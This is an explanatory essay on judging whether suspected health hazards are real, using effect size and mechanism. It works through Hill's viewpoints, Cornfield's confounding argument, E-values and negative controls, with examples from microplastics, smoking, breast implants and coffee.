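# Effect Size and Mechanism as Tests of Whether a Suspected Hazard Is Real

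## Judging a hazard that cannot be tested directly

Epidemiologists study who falls ill, where, and why. Much of their work concerns suspected hazards, such as a chemical, a drug or a kind of radiation that may be making people sick. Sometimes an experiment can settle the matter, but often none can, and people have to judge from data on exposures and illnesses in ordinary life. Two questions are then especially important. The first is how much more disease there is among people exposed to the suspected cause than among people who were not, which is the effect size. The second is whether anyone knows of a mechanism, a way for the cause to produce the harm.

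Microplastics, plastic particles less than 5 millimetres across, are a current example. They come off tyres, synthetic clothes, chopping boards and tea bags. The Skeptic's *How worried should we really be about microplastics?* (2026) lists salt, honey, beer and tap water among their routes into the body. Kara Meister, a surgeon at Stanford, has been collecting the tonsils she removes from children and found particles in all of them. She told National Geographic that the question is whether the particles affect health or are "innocent bystanders".

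There is some reason to worry. Researchers found plastic in the carotid plaques (fatty deposits in the main arteries of the neck) of about 60% of more than 200 surgical patients. *Tackling the global plastic pollution crisis* reports that patients with detectable particles had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths than the others over about the next 34 months. *Goals in Nutrition Science 2025–2030* puts the difference at 4.5-fold.

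The obvious way to test whether microplastics are harmful would be to feed them to half of a large group of volunteers and see what happens, but *We are guinea pigs in a worldwide experiment on microplastics*, in The Conversation, points out that this would be unethical. *Association and causation in epidemiology* (Wakeford, 2015) states the general rule that researchers may not deliberately expose people to something potentially harmful when those people have no realistic prospect of benefiting.

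Even if it were permitted, the trial would probably fail. Some harms take decades to appear. *Microplastics Linked to Deadly Cancer* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some scientists suspect the recent rise of colon cancer in young adults stems from risk factors that first arose half a century ago. Many harms are also rare. Suppose a disease strikes 5 people in 10,000 during a study and the exposure doubles that rate. With 1,000 volunteers in each arm, the researchers should expect one case among the exposed and half a case among the rest, which is too few to show whether the exposure is harmful.

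It is also hard to find groups to compare. Researchers have found plastic everywhere they have looked, from mountain lakes to the middle of the ocean, so there is no unexposed control group, as Bradley notes in *Microplastics Impact Study Hindered by Lack of Control Group*. Researchers can still compare levels of exposure, because some people take in far more plastic than others. One American survey suggests that people who drink bottled water may swallow 90,000 particles a year from it, compared with 4,000 for people who drink tap water. But people who buy bottled water may differ from people who don't in many other ways. A trial that lowered exposure, say with filters, would be ethical, though the delay and the rarity would still be problems and both groups would continue to breathe in plastic.

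Animal experiments can partly replace experiments on people. Researchers at Central South University in China gave polystyrene over a long period to mice with a genetic modification that made colon cancer more likely, and the mice developed more tumours and worse ones. It is hard to say how much this implies for people without the modification, at the doses people get. Judging the hazard therefore still depends on observational data from people going about their lives.

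### Reading the numbers

A hypothetical study will help define the terms. Suppose researchers count cases of a lung disease among 100,000 people who work with plastic dust and 100,000 who do not.

| | Exposed: people | Exposed: cases | Unexposed: people | Unexposed: cases | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40,000 | 88 | 15,000 | 33 | 1 |
| Non-smokers | 60,000 | 12 | 85,000 | 17 | 1 |
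| Everyone | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 50 | 2 |

The bottom row shows an association, a statistical link between an exposure and an outcome that may or may not be causal. The relative risk is the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. Here it is 2, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. Absolute risk is the share of people harmed, which is 10 in 10,000 among the dust workers and 5 in 10,000 among the others. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the disease is twice as common among dust workers or that 9,990 in 10,000 of them never get it.

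Chance is the first explanation to rule out. If the dust had no effect and the two groups were the same size, chance would split the 150 cases at least as unevenly as 100 to 50 less than once in 10,000 tries. In a study one tenth the size, with the same relative risk of 2, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 about 30% of the time. Researchers usually express this difference with a 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimate that allows for chance. The interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.9 in the small study and from about 1.4 to 2.8 in the large one.

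So chance is a poor explanation of the bottom row, but the dust is still harmless. Exposed and unexposed smokers fall ill at the same rate (22 in 10,000), as do exposed and unexposed non-smokers (2 in 10,000). The dust workers have more disease only because more of them smoke. Smoking is a confounder here, meaning a third factor, linked to both the exposure and the outcome, that can make a harmless exposure look harmful. The researchers could see this because they had asked about smoking; otherwise they would have had only the bottom row.

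A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe the harm is at a given exposure. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies suspected causes of cancer, considers this distinction fundamental. According to its *Preamble* (2019), which sets out its methods, IARC will identify a hazard even where the risk appears low, partly because many people may be exposed at low levels. When IARC announced in October 2015 that processed meats are a known human carcinogen, it was judging the quality of the evidence. *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication* (Sandman, 2016) distinguishes that judgment from how serious the risk is.

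### How a harmless exposure comes to look harmful

Chance produces more false alarms than the invented study suggests, because researchers test many exposures. They commonly call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If they test a hundred harmless exposures, about five will give statistically significant results.

Confounding is probably the most familiar problem. When researchers linked a class of heartburn drugs to dementia, Cosmos' *It's ignorant panic that is a health risk* noted that people who take the drugs tend to be older and fatter and are more likely to smoke, any of which might account for the link. Statistical adjustment helps with the confounders researchers thought to measure. Measuring them is hard with plastics, since a single product may contain thousands of chemicals and additives.

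Bias is error that comes from how a study is designed or its data gathered, and neither a larger sample nor repeating the study in the same way removes it. (IARC also counts confounding as a bias, but it is easier to keep the two separate.) Selection bias arises when a person's exposure or illness affects whether that person ends up in the study. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill used an example from his colleague Heady. Researchers ask patients awaiting surgery for a peptic ulcer about recent crises at home, and for comparison they ask patients awaiting a hernia operation. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital at once for a perforated ulcer, but he can postpone a hernia operation. The hernia group therefore loses people who have had a recent crisis, and domestic trouble appears to bring on ulcers.

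Information bias comes from measuring the exposure or the illness badly. Plastic particles are hard to measure because plastic in the laboratory can contaminate the samples. According to a 2025 commentary in *Nature*, summarised in Food Packaging Forum's *A call for robust science on microplastics*, most studies of particles in people rest on fewer than 50 samples and lack controls for contamination. Random contamination would tend to make a real link harder to detect. Contamination could create a false link only if it affected samples from people who later became ill more than it affected other samples.

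Cause and effect may also be reversed. Hill asked whether certain jobs promote tuberculosis or whether people prone to tuberculosis, or already infected, choose those jobs. Similarly, more dangerous plaques in the neck arteries could conceivably trap more particles.

Finally, reporting bias, the publication of some results and suppression of others, makes the published record look more alarming than the full one. The University of Birmingham's *When it comes to microplastics and human health* describes a young field with few standard methods and "a hunger to publish dramatic results quickly".

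### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill had worked on this problem for years. He and the epidemiologist Richard Doll had run some of the studies that linked smoking to lung cancer, and eminent people, including the statistician Ronald Fisher, had then disputed what the link meant. On 14 January 1965, Hill gave the president's address at the first meeting of the Royal Society of Medicine's new Section of Occupational Medicine in London. In the address, *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), he asked in what circumstances observers who have found a clear association that chance is unlikely to explain may conclude that it is causal.

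He had no wish to discuss the philosophy of causes. For preventive medicine, what mattered was whether changing the environment would change how often people fell ill. He then offered nine things to consider, in this order:

1. Strength: how much more common the illness is among the exposed.
2. Consistency: whether different observers, in different places and by different methods, find the same link.
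3. Specificity: whether the link is confined to particular people and particular diseases.
4. Temporality: whether the exposure came before the illness.
5. Biological gradient: whether more exposure goes with more illness.
6. Plausibility: whether biology offers a way for the exposure to cause the illness.
7. Coherence: whether a causal reading fits the known facts about the disease.
8. Experiment: whether removing the exposure reduces the illness.
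9. Analogy: whether a similar exposure already has a similar effect to its name.

Hill put strength of association first on his list and plausibility sixth. He thought plausibility would be helpful but that nobody could demand it, because it depends on what biologists know at the time.

Hill was firm that his nine viewpoints were not rules. None of them could prove or disprove causation, and none "can be required as a *sine qua non*". They were meant to help people decide whether any other explanation of the facts was as likely as cause and effect. Later readers have often treated them as rules anyway. Rosner (2015) points out that Hill never used the word "criteria", yet American lawyers invoke his list in court to get opposing experts disqualified. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity*, a review from August 2026, states that Hill made an exception for temporality.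 The sentence quoted above contains no such exception, although people understandably want one because a cause has to come before its effect.

### The two heuristics

The effect-size heuristic comes from the first item on Hill's list, which holds that, other things being equal, the stronger the association between an exposure and a harm, the more likely it is that the exposure causes the harm. IARC's reason is that confounding is less likely to produce a strong association than a weak one. Hill put no number on "strong", but *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) reports that one widely used system for grading medical evidence counts a relative risk of 2 to 5 as large. The invented dust barely meets that standard even though it is harmless.

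People often mistake statistical significance for effect size. A significance test addresses only chance, and its result depends heavily on how many people are in the study. If two groups of equal size had 51,000 and 50,000 cases, the difference would comfortably pass the usual test, even though the relative risk would be only 1.02. Wakeford warns that an extremely significant result may well come from bias and should make researchers look harder for other explanations. A large effect may hardly need a test. In 1930 Hill compared Lancashire cotton workers who cleaned the raw cotton with others in the same mills who met little of the dust. The cleaners had over three times as much respiratory illness and no more illness of other kinds. Hill reported the results in 36 tables and, looking back in 1965, found no significance tests among them. He also complained that researchers far too often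 deduce "no difference" from "no significant difference".

Absolute risk is the better guide to a hazard's practical importance, which is a separate question from whether the hazard is real. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow recorded 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied sewage-polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 among customers of a cleaner rival. Fewer than one house in a hundred had a death even on the dirty supply, but the 14-to-1 ratio pointed to the water. An exposure with a small relative risk can also cause more cases than one with a large relative risk. Multiplying the risk of a one-in-a-million disease by ten adds 9 cases per million people, while raising the risk of a one-in-ten disease by a tenth adds 10,000 per million, with a relative risk of only 1.1, which is much harder to tell apart from bias.

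Under the mechanism heuristic, a claim of harm is more likely to be true if there is a known causal route from the exposure to the harm. Evidence for such a route consists of observations that particles get into the tissue in question, that they have an effect there at the doses people receive, and that this effect is enough to cause the illness. A plausible story in which plastic particles irritate tissue and the irritation leads to disease is not evidence. Hashemi (2026), in *Microplastics Have Been Linked With Myriad Human Health Problems*, describes laboratory experiments suggesting that plastic can react with water in the body to make highly reactive molecules, which can lead to inflammation. That is a possible early step, but much more would have to happen to cause a heart attack. Mechanism can also be a reason to doubt a finding. The *Nature* commentary objected to reports of particles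 larger than 10 micrometres in human tissue, on the grounds that particles of that size probably cannot get in.

A "heuristic" here is a fallible shortcut that can shift a judgement but not settle it. One of Hill's closest colleagues called Hill's viewpoints an "aid to thought", a phrase that Lucas and McMichael (2005) repeat with approval in *Association or causation*, and it suits both heuristics. For microplastics, both currently give grounds for suspicion, since a 4.5-fold difference is large and the chemistry is at least suggestive. *From Bakelite to Biohazard*, a review from December 2025, still concludes that the evidence supports plausibility and correlation but does not show cause, because many of the studies are small and short and control poorly for other pollutants.

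How strong the evidence must be before anyone should act on a suspected hazard depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Hill would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, since little harm would follow if the suspicion proved wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed.

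## Why a large effect is hard to explain away

Percivall Pott, an eighteenth-century London surgeon, concluded that sweeping chimneys caused cancer of the scrotum. He had only compared the occupations of patients with the cancer with those of patients with other diseases. Hill thought Pott could get the right answer this way because the excess among sweeps was enormous. Even in the 1910s, sweeps died of scrotal cancer at about 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils.

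Hill's other examples of a strong association were lung cancer, which killed cigarette smokers at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and Snow's 14-to-1 ratio in the cholera epidemic. He contrasted lung cancer with coronary thrombosis, a clot in an artery of the heart, which killed smokers at most twice as often as non-smokers. He saw good evidence that smoking was a cause there too, but admitted that it was much easier to think of other explanations, such as smokers exercising less or eating differently. Any other explanation for the excess of lung cancer would have to be so closely linked to smoking, and to the number of cigarettes smoked, that somebody should have noticed it. If nobody could name one, Hill felt entitled to ignore the "armchair critic" who insisted that it might exist.

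All these figures are ratios, though Hill could have used differences. Among British doctors, the annual death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers and 2.27 per 1,000 for those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. A health minister would want to know the difference, 2.2 extra deaths per 1,000 each year, but Hill considered the ratio of 32 far more informative about the cause. He didn't explain why at any length, but Jerome Cornfield, an American statistician, and five colleagues had offered an explanation six years earlier, during the dispute over smoking.

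### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's hormone

Ronald Fisher had helped to develop the randomised experiment, and he thought the evidence against cigarettes fell well short of that standard. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he accepted that smoking and lung cancer went together, but argued that early cancer might lead people to smoke, or that something else might cause both. Assigning people to smoke at random would rule out both possibilities, but nobody could order a thousand teenagers to smoke 30 cigarettes a day. Although nineteen studies had by then agreed with Hill and Doll, Fisher called them repetitions of the same kind of evidence.

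He took seriously the idea that the early stages of lung cancer cause a slight irritation, for which people console themselves with cigarettes. He thought a common cause more likely, though, and the obvious candidate was a person's genes. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer, and people seem to take to cigarettes, or to pipes, because they are "made that way". If the same genes inclined people to smoke and to develop lung cancer, smokers would have more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. Fisher also had an awkward fact on his side. In Hill and Doll's first study the cancer patients were less likely than the other patients to say that they inhaled. (Hill and Doll suspected that the patients had misunderstood the question.)

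Cornfield and his colleagues replied to the common-cause theory with arithmetic. Suppose cigarettes are harmless, and smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer only because they are more likely to produce a hormone X. The hormone must then be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers produce it, at least 90% of smokers must. If 12% do, at least 108% of smokers would have to, which is impossible.

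The reason for "at least" is that some people without the hormone also get lung cancer, and they dilute the contrast. Let p1 be the share of smokers with the hormone, p0 the share of non-smokers with it, and k the number of times by which it multiplies the risk. The relative risk that a harmless cigarette would appear to have is then

(1 + (k − 1) × p1) / (1 + (k − 1) × p0)

If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the hormone, a tenfold effect on cancer (k = 10) gives an apparent relative risk of only 4.8. A hundredfold effect gives 8.3 and a thousandfold effect 8.9. The apparent relative risk stays below 9, the ratio of p1 to p0, however strong the hormone's effect.

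This meant critics could no longer just say that some unknown factor might be responsible, because the factor had to meet a numerical condition. Cornfield and his colleagues could say that nobody had found or even suggested one that did. According to Schield, a statistician who has campaigned to make Cornfield's work better known, Fisher never replied.

The smoking data supported a ratio of about nine. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* records that the US government's 1964 review combined seven studies that had followed smokers and non-smokers over time, and found a mortality ratio of 10.8. The lowest ratio in any of the seven was 4.9. In another 1964 study, the epidemiologist Cuyler Hammond matched 36,975 heavy smokers with men who had never smoked regularly but were similar in age, education, drinking, past illness and much else. The ratio was still 9.17, with a 95%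 confidence interval from about 5 to 18.

Fisher was partly right. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes the later discovery of variants on chromosome 15 that affect both how people smoke and, separately, their risk of lung cancer. But among people who smoke the same amount, carrying two copies of the variant multiplies the odds of lung cancer by only about 1.7. A confounder cannot create a relative risk larger than its own effect on the disease, so accounting for this gene could reduce a ninefold risk to no lower than 5.3.

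Cornfield's arithmetic doesn't address Fisher's other idea, that early cancer makes people smoke. It also doesn't justify dismissing small relative risks. Jan Vandenbroucke, an epidemiologist whom Schield quotes, complains that people have turned the argument around to do this, sometimes with a fixed cut-off, which the 1959 paper never did. It is easier to imagine a confounder that would explain a small relative risk, but someone still has to show that it is there.

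### Were ratios the right choice?

Cornfield and his colleagues introduced the rule that relative risk is for judging causes and absolute risk is for judging practical importance, and epidemiologists have taught it ever since. Poole argues in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* that the reasoning behind the rule was flawed and may have done some damage.

His evidence comes from a large American study of the 1950s, which found these death rates:

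| Cause of death | Smokers, per 100,000 a year | Non-smokers, per 100,000 a year | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 104 | 10 | 10.7 | 94 |
| Coronary artery disease | 879 | 516 | 1.7 | 363 |

Lung cancer stands out when the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers are compared by ratio, but the difference between the rates is almost four times as large for heart disease. The statistician Joseph Berkson looked at the differences, saw that smokers died more often of many diseases, and found it "quite incredible" that smoking could cause them all. He concluded that the studies were flawed. He was wrong, since smoking does cause many of those diseases, but Poole thinks Berkson read the numbers better than Cornfield did.

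Poole's best example is bad temper. When researchers asked people how often they felt like smashing things for no good reason, 2.0% of smokers answered "very often", compared with 0.8% of non-smokers. Bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers. By Cornfield's test, that is far too little to explain smokers' tenfold risk of lung cancer, but it might explain a relative risk of 1.7 for heart disease.

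The differences in percentage points rule out bad temper as the whole explanation. Over the 44 months of the study, about 3.2% of smokers and 1.9% of non-smokers died of coronary disease, a gap of 1.3 points. Bad temper was only 1.2 points more common among smokers. So even if it had killed everyone who had it within the 44 months, it could have produced at most 1.2 points of the gap. Poole conjectures that the neglect of such differences delayed agreement about smoking and heart disease. The Surgeon General did not call smoking a cause of heart disease without qualification until 1979.

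Ding and VanderWeele (2014), in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference*, point out that 1.2 and 1.3 are uncomfortably close, and that the gap in coronary deaths in the study of British doctors was only 1.2 points. This seems a fair criticism of the comparison by itself, although the explanation would still need bad temper to be almost always fatal. Ding and VanderWeele also partly defend ratios, because the limits that apply to differences become weaker when a confounder has more than two categories, as a gene with three possible combinations does, while the limits that apply to ratios stay the same.

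Poole accepts that there is a more practical reason to prefer ratios when a disease is rare. In the American study, the smokers' excess of lung cancer deaths was about a third of a percentage point over the 44 months. Smokers and non-smokers must differ by more than that in hundreds of ways, so the difference rules out almost no alternative explanations. The ratio rules out far more, because few things are ten times as common among smokers.

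### How strong a confounder would have to be

Cornfield's condition concerns one link, between the confounder and the exposure. A confounder also has to affect the disease, and when both links are of moderate strength the distortion is smaller than either. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out the most that a confounder can do, given the strength of both. They call the result the bounding factor:

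B = RR(UD) × RR(EU) / (RR(UD) + RR(EU) − 1)

E is the exposure, D is the disease, and U is the unmeasured confounder. RR(EU) is how many times more common the confounder is among exposed people than unexposed people. RR(UD) is the factor by which the confounder multiplies the risk of the disease. (If the confounder has several levels, RR(EU) is the largest such ratio for any level, and RR(UD) compares the level with the highest risk to the level with the lowest.) Dividing the observed relative risk by B gives the lowest possible true relative risk.

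In the previous section's invented example, smoking was 2.7 times as common among the workers exposed to dust, and it multiplied the rate of lung disease by 11. B is therefore 2.3. A researcher who knew the first two numbers, but had no record of who smoked, would have realised that smoking might account for the entire observed relative risk of 2.

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, apply the formula to a study of infant feeding. Babies who received only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies who received only breast milk. The researchers had adjusted for birth weight, family income, the mother's education and other factors, but had no data on whether the mother smoked. Suppose smoking was twice as common among mothers who didn't breastfeed, and that it multiplied a baby's risk of dying by four. Then B is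 4 × 2 / (4 + 2 − 1), or 1.6, and the relative risk falls from 3.9 to no lower than 2.4. Smoking of that strength could explain only part of the association.

Usually nobody knows what numbers to put in. VanderWeele and Ding therefore proposed working backwards to the E-value, the least strength a confounder needs, in its links with both exposure and outcome, to explain an association away. If both links have the same strength x, then B is x² / (2x − 1). Setting this equal to the observed relative risk and solving for x gives

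E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For formula feeding, that is 3.9 + √(3.9 × 2.9), or about 7.3. A hidden factor could explain away the association if it were 7.3 times as common among formula-fed babies and also multiplied the risk of death by 7.3. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger. A factor five times as common among formula-fed babies would have to multiply the risk of death by about 14.

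| Association | Relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| A slight effect | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| The invented dust workers | 2 | 3.4 |
| Formula feeding and fatal respiratory infection | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Smoking and lung cancer | 9 | 17.5 |
| Sewage-polluted water and cholera | 14 | 27.5 |
| Chimney sweeping and scrotal cancer | 200 | 399.5 |

A relative risk of 1.2 is easy to explain away. It takes only a factor that is 1.7 times as common among the exposed and raises the risk by 70%, and in many studies income, diet or exercise could plausibly be such a factor. It is very hard to think of a factor that could explain away a relative risk of 9. Cornfield had understated his case. In the American study with a relative risk of 10.73, his condition required a gene 10.73 times as common among smokers. Ding and VanderWeele calculate that even if such a gene also multiplied the risk of cancer by 10.73, smokers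 would still have almost twice the risk of non-smokers. If the two figures were equal, each would have to be about 21 (the E-value) to explain away the whole association.

Several weaker confounders can combine, so moderate relative risks are easier to explain away than they look. A factor that is twice as common among the exposed and doubles the risk has a bounding factor of 1.33. Three independent factors of this kind could together produce a relative risk of nearly 2.4. Reaching 9 would take eight of them, each present in every smoker and in only half of non-smokers.

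The estimate is subject to chance, so VanderWeele and Ding also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. For formula feeding, that end is 1.8 and its E-value is 3.0. This second E-value matters in small studies. Zhang and Small discuss a 1987 study in which women who consumed a moderate amount of caffeine during pregnancy were 2.3 times as likely to have an underweight baby. The E-value for 2.3 is 4.0, but the lower end of the interval was 1.1, which has an E-value of only 1.4. In a later trial, giving decaffeinated coffee to some pregnant women who had been drinking at least three cups a day made no difference to their babies' weight.

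A highly significant result can still have a low E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two apparent benefits of breastfeeding. Breastfeeding was associated with a 20% reduction in childhood leukaemia, a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 tries, and with a halving of the mother's odds of ovarian cancer, which chance would produce 6 times in 1,000. But the E-value for leukaemia is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer, and VanderWeele and Ding think the case for a causal effect is arguably better for ovarian cancer.

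### What an E-value leaves out

VanderWeele and Ding wanted every observational study of causes to report an E-value. Some epidemiologists and statisticians would rather that none did.

In *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) object that the E-value adds nothing to the relative risk it is calculated from. The table above supports this objection, since for any relative risk above about 2, the E-value is close to 0.5 less than twice the relative risk. They also fear that an automatic calculation will give researchers an excuse not to think about which confounders are likely. There is no general rule for how large an E-value must be to be reassuring. A value of 3 would be reassuring in a study that had already adjusted for income, smoking, age and illness, but not at all in one that had adjusted for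 nothing.

A related difficulty is that an E-value gives only the threshold strength a confounder would need to explain away the observed association, not the probability that such a confounder exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) calls the method descriptive for this reason and tries to attach probabilities to the thresholds, which requires someone to judge beforehand how strong confounders tend to be.

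MacLehose, Ahern, Poole and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, dispute the claim that the method needs no assumptions. A confounder reaches the full bounding factor only if every exposed person has it. Smoking could have produced a relative risk of 2.3 among the dust workers if all of them had smoked, but only 40% did, so it produced 2. Real confounders are rarely close to universal among exposed people, so they generally have to be stronger than the E-value to explain an association away. MacLehose and colleagues recommend that researchers with a particular confounder in mind, such as smoking among mothers, look up how common it is and estimate its effect directly.

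This criticism makes large effects more secure, because it means that the E-value errs on the side of doubt. The more serious problem with relying on effect size is that the E-value covers only confounding, as VanderWeele and Ding say. If ill people are more likely to remember an exposure, or if exposed people are more likely to be diagnosed, the relative risk, and therefore the E-value, can be large without any confounder.

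### Measuring bias with harmless exposures

Negative controls partly fill both gaps. A negative control is an exposure and an outcome known to be causally unrelated. If researchers using a study method find a link between them, it must come from bias, confounding or chance, and its size gives some idea of how large the method's errors can be.

Earlier studies had found that elderly people who had a flu vaccination were much less likely to die during the winter. Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, looked at deaths before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have been preventing flu. The vaccinated already had only 0.39 times the death rate of the unvaccinated, which means the unvaccinated were dying at about 2.6 times the rate of the vaccinated. This is most likely because people who are frail or close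 to death often don't get vaccinated. So a relative risk of 2 or 3 can come entirely from differences between the people in a study, at least when the people are old and the outcome is death.

A single negative control may be unrepresentative. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, used sets of negative controls to examine research on the side effects of drugs. They chose three published studies with different designs and repeated each as closely as they could. They then ran the same designs on drugs that nobody believed to cause the outcome. Far more of these results were statistically significant than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

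The spread of results for harmless drugs provides a new standard for judging a suspect drug. In an invented example, a method applied to 50 harmless drugs usually gives relative risks between 0.6 and 1.8. A relative risk of 1.5 for a suspect drug would then mean very little, however many patients were in the study, while a relative risk of 9 would be well outside the range the method usually gives for harmless drugs. Schuemie and colleagues turned this comparison into a formula for recalculating statistical significance, which they call calibration. When they applied it to results gathered automatically from the medical literature, at least 54% of the statistically significant results were no longer significant.

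This suggests that ordinary significance tests greatly understate the uncertainty in this kind of research, and that small effects are most affected. It doesn't mean that 54% of the results were false, because a real but modest effect can also lose its significance, and the figure depends on how well three designs represent a large and varied literature.

Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, tested calibration on simulated and real health records and found that it can make researchers substantially more likely to miss real effects. Calibration also assumes that the bias affecting the suspect drug comes from the same distribution as the biases affecting the harmless ones, which may be untrue. For example, doctors might give a new heart drug mainly to their sickest patients, and testing antihistamines and skin creams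 would not reveal the resulting bias. For someone trying to detect hazards, missing a real one may be worse than raising a false alarm, so a result that loses statistical significance after calibration could still be worth following up.

### Breast implants

Silicone breast implants have been suspected of causing both autoimmune disease and cancer, and the two effect sizes turned out to be very different.

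In the 1980s and early 1990s, doctors reported cases of women with silicone breast implants who developed connective-tissue diseases, such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted silicone implants in 1992, and lawsuits drove one manufacturer, Dow Corning, into bankruptcy. Case reports alone couldn't show that the implants caused the diseases. If a million women have implants, and one woman in a hundred develops such a disease anyway, 10,000 women will have both by coincidence.

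Comparisons between women with and without implants did not support the fear. Janowsky, Kupper and Hulka (2000), in *Meta-analyses of the relation between silicone breast implants and the risk of connective-tissue diseases*, pooled the available studies and found a relative risk of 0.80 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.04). Confounding could hide a real effect as well as create a false one, but it would have to do so in many studies at once, and there is no obvious reason why women with implants would otherwise have had unusually low rates of these diseases.

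In 2019, Coroneos and colleagues reported in *US FDA Breast Implant Postapproval Studies* that some of these diseases were six to eight times as common among women with silicone implants as in the general population. The E-values for these ratios are above 11. But the study had no control group of its own and compared the women with published population rates. The FDA publicly disagreed with its conclusions, citing inconsistencies in the data and possible bias. Even with a high E-value, the difference could come from how the diseases were recorded in the two populations.

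Anaplastic large-cell lymphoma is a rare cancer of the immune system. In women with breast implants, it can grow in the breast, usually around the implant. In *Breast Implants and the Risk of Anaplastic Large-Cell Lymphoma in the Breast*, De Boer and colleagues (2018) identified 43 Dutch women with this lymphoma in the breast. Of these, 32 had an implant in the affected breast, compared with only one of 146 women with other breast lymphomas. That gives an odds ratio of 422, which is close to the relative risk because the disease is so rare.

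The estimate is very imprecise because only one woman in the comparison group had implants, and its confidence interval runs from 53 to more than 3,000. Yet even 53 has an E-value of about 105. It is hard to imagine a trait that would make women a hundred times as likely to have implants and, for some unrelated reason, a hundred times as likely to develop this one lymphoma in the breast. Biased record-keeping is also unlikely to produce such a contrast, because the comparison women had lymphomas of the breast too, and their doctors had good reason to record an implant. De Boer and colleagues estimated that the implants cause about one case of the lymphoma by the age of 75 for every 6,920 women who have them.

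## False large effects and real small ones

Associations as strong as the one between breast implants and lymphoma are rare. Most relative risks that epidemiologists argue about are between 1 and 3. In that range, a fairly large effect can be false and a very small one can be real.

### Coffee and pancreatic cancer

In March 1981 MacMahon, Yen and colleagues at the Harvard School of Public Health reported in *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* that coffee drinkers were more likely to get pancreatic cancer. They had asked 369 patients with the cancer and 644 other patients about their use of coffee, tea, alcohol and tobacco. After adjustment for smoking, people who drank up to two cups of coffee a day had 1.8 times the risk of people who drank none (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.0). For three or more cups a day, the relative risk was 2.7 (1.6 to 4.7).

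This looked like good evidence. Chance was an unlikely explanation, smoking didn't account for the link, and more coffee went with more cancer, at least when the researchers combined the sexes. The E-value for 2.7 is 4.8. The researchers estimated that coffee might be responsible for up to half the cases of a disease that killed about 20,000 Americans a year. Brian MacMahon, the lead researcher, said in an interview that spring (Epi Monitor's *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*) that he had thought about the results for two years before publishing them and had stopped drinking coffee.

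The weak point was the comparison group, which contained many patients with stomach and bowel disorders. Such people often cut down on coffee because it upsets them or because a doctor tells them to. Suppose that coffee is harmless, and that 60% of both the general population and people with pancreatic cancer drink a lot of it. If only 36% of the comparison patients do, the odds of drinking a lot of coffee are 2.7 times as high among the cancer patients (60 to 40) as among the comparison patients (36 to 64).

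MacMahon replied that pancreatic cancer also begins with digestive symptoms, so patients with digestive complaints might be the fairer comparison. He added that the interviewers had asked about the coffee patients drank before they became ill. He conceded that the relative risks fell when he left out the patients with digestive complaints, but said the association remained.

Later studies contradicted his result. Five years afterwards, his own group published more data in Hsieh, MacMahon and colleagues (1986), *Coffee and pancreatic cancer (chapter 2)*, and found only a slight increase among the heaviest drinkers. IARC's *Drinking Coffee, Mate, and Very Hot Beverages* (2018) reviewed 20 cohort studies and 22 case-control studies that had accounted for smoking, and found no evidence of a link. Cohort studies avoid MacMahon's problem because researchers ask a large group of people about coffee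 before anyone falls ill. Bae and Shim (2020), in *Coffee Consumption and Pancreatic Cancer Risk*, pooled 12 cohorts with 3.2 million people and 10,587 cases, and found a relative risk of 0.98 (0.88 to 1.10) for the heaviest drinkers compared with the lightest. A few analyses still find a higher risk, including a meta-analysis, cited in *Coffee Consumption and Its Potential Implications for Digestive Tract Carcinogenesis* (2026), that found an increase of about 6% per daily cup.

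A bigger study of patients from the same wards would probably have given much the same relative risk, with a narrower confidence interval.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Chance can also produce a false large effect, usually by inflating a real but small one. Suppose an exposure has a true relative risk of 1.2, and a study estimates its logarithm with a standard error of 0.3, which is about what 44 cases of a rare disease would give. An increase is statistically significant only if the estimated logarithm is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. That is 0.59, which corresponds to a relative risk of 1.8, so any significant increase the study finds will be well above the true 1.2.

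If 100 teams ran this study, about nine would find a significant increase. Their typical estimate would be 2.0, so an exposure that raises the risk by 20% would appear to double it. If only those nine teams published, the literature would look both consistent and alarming. A study would need about 950 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect.

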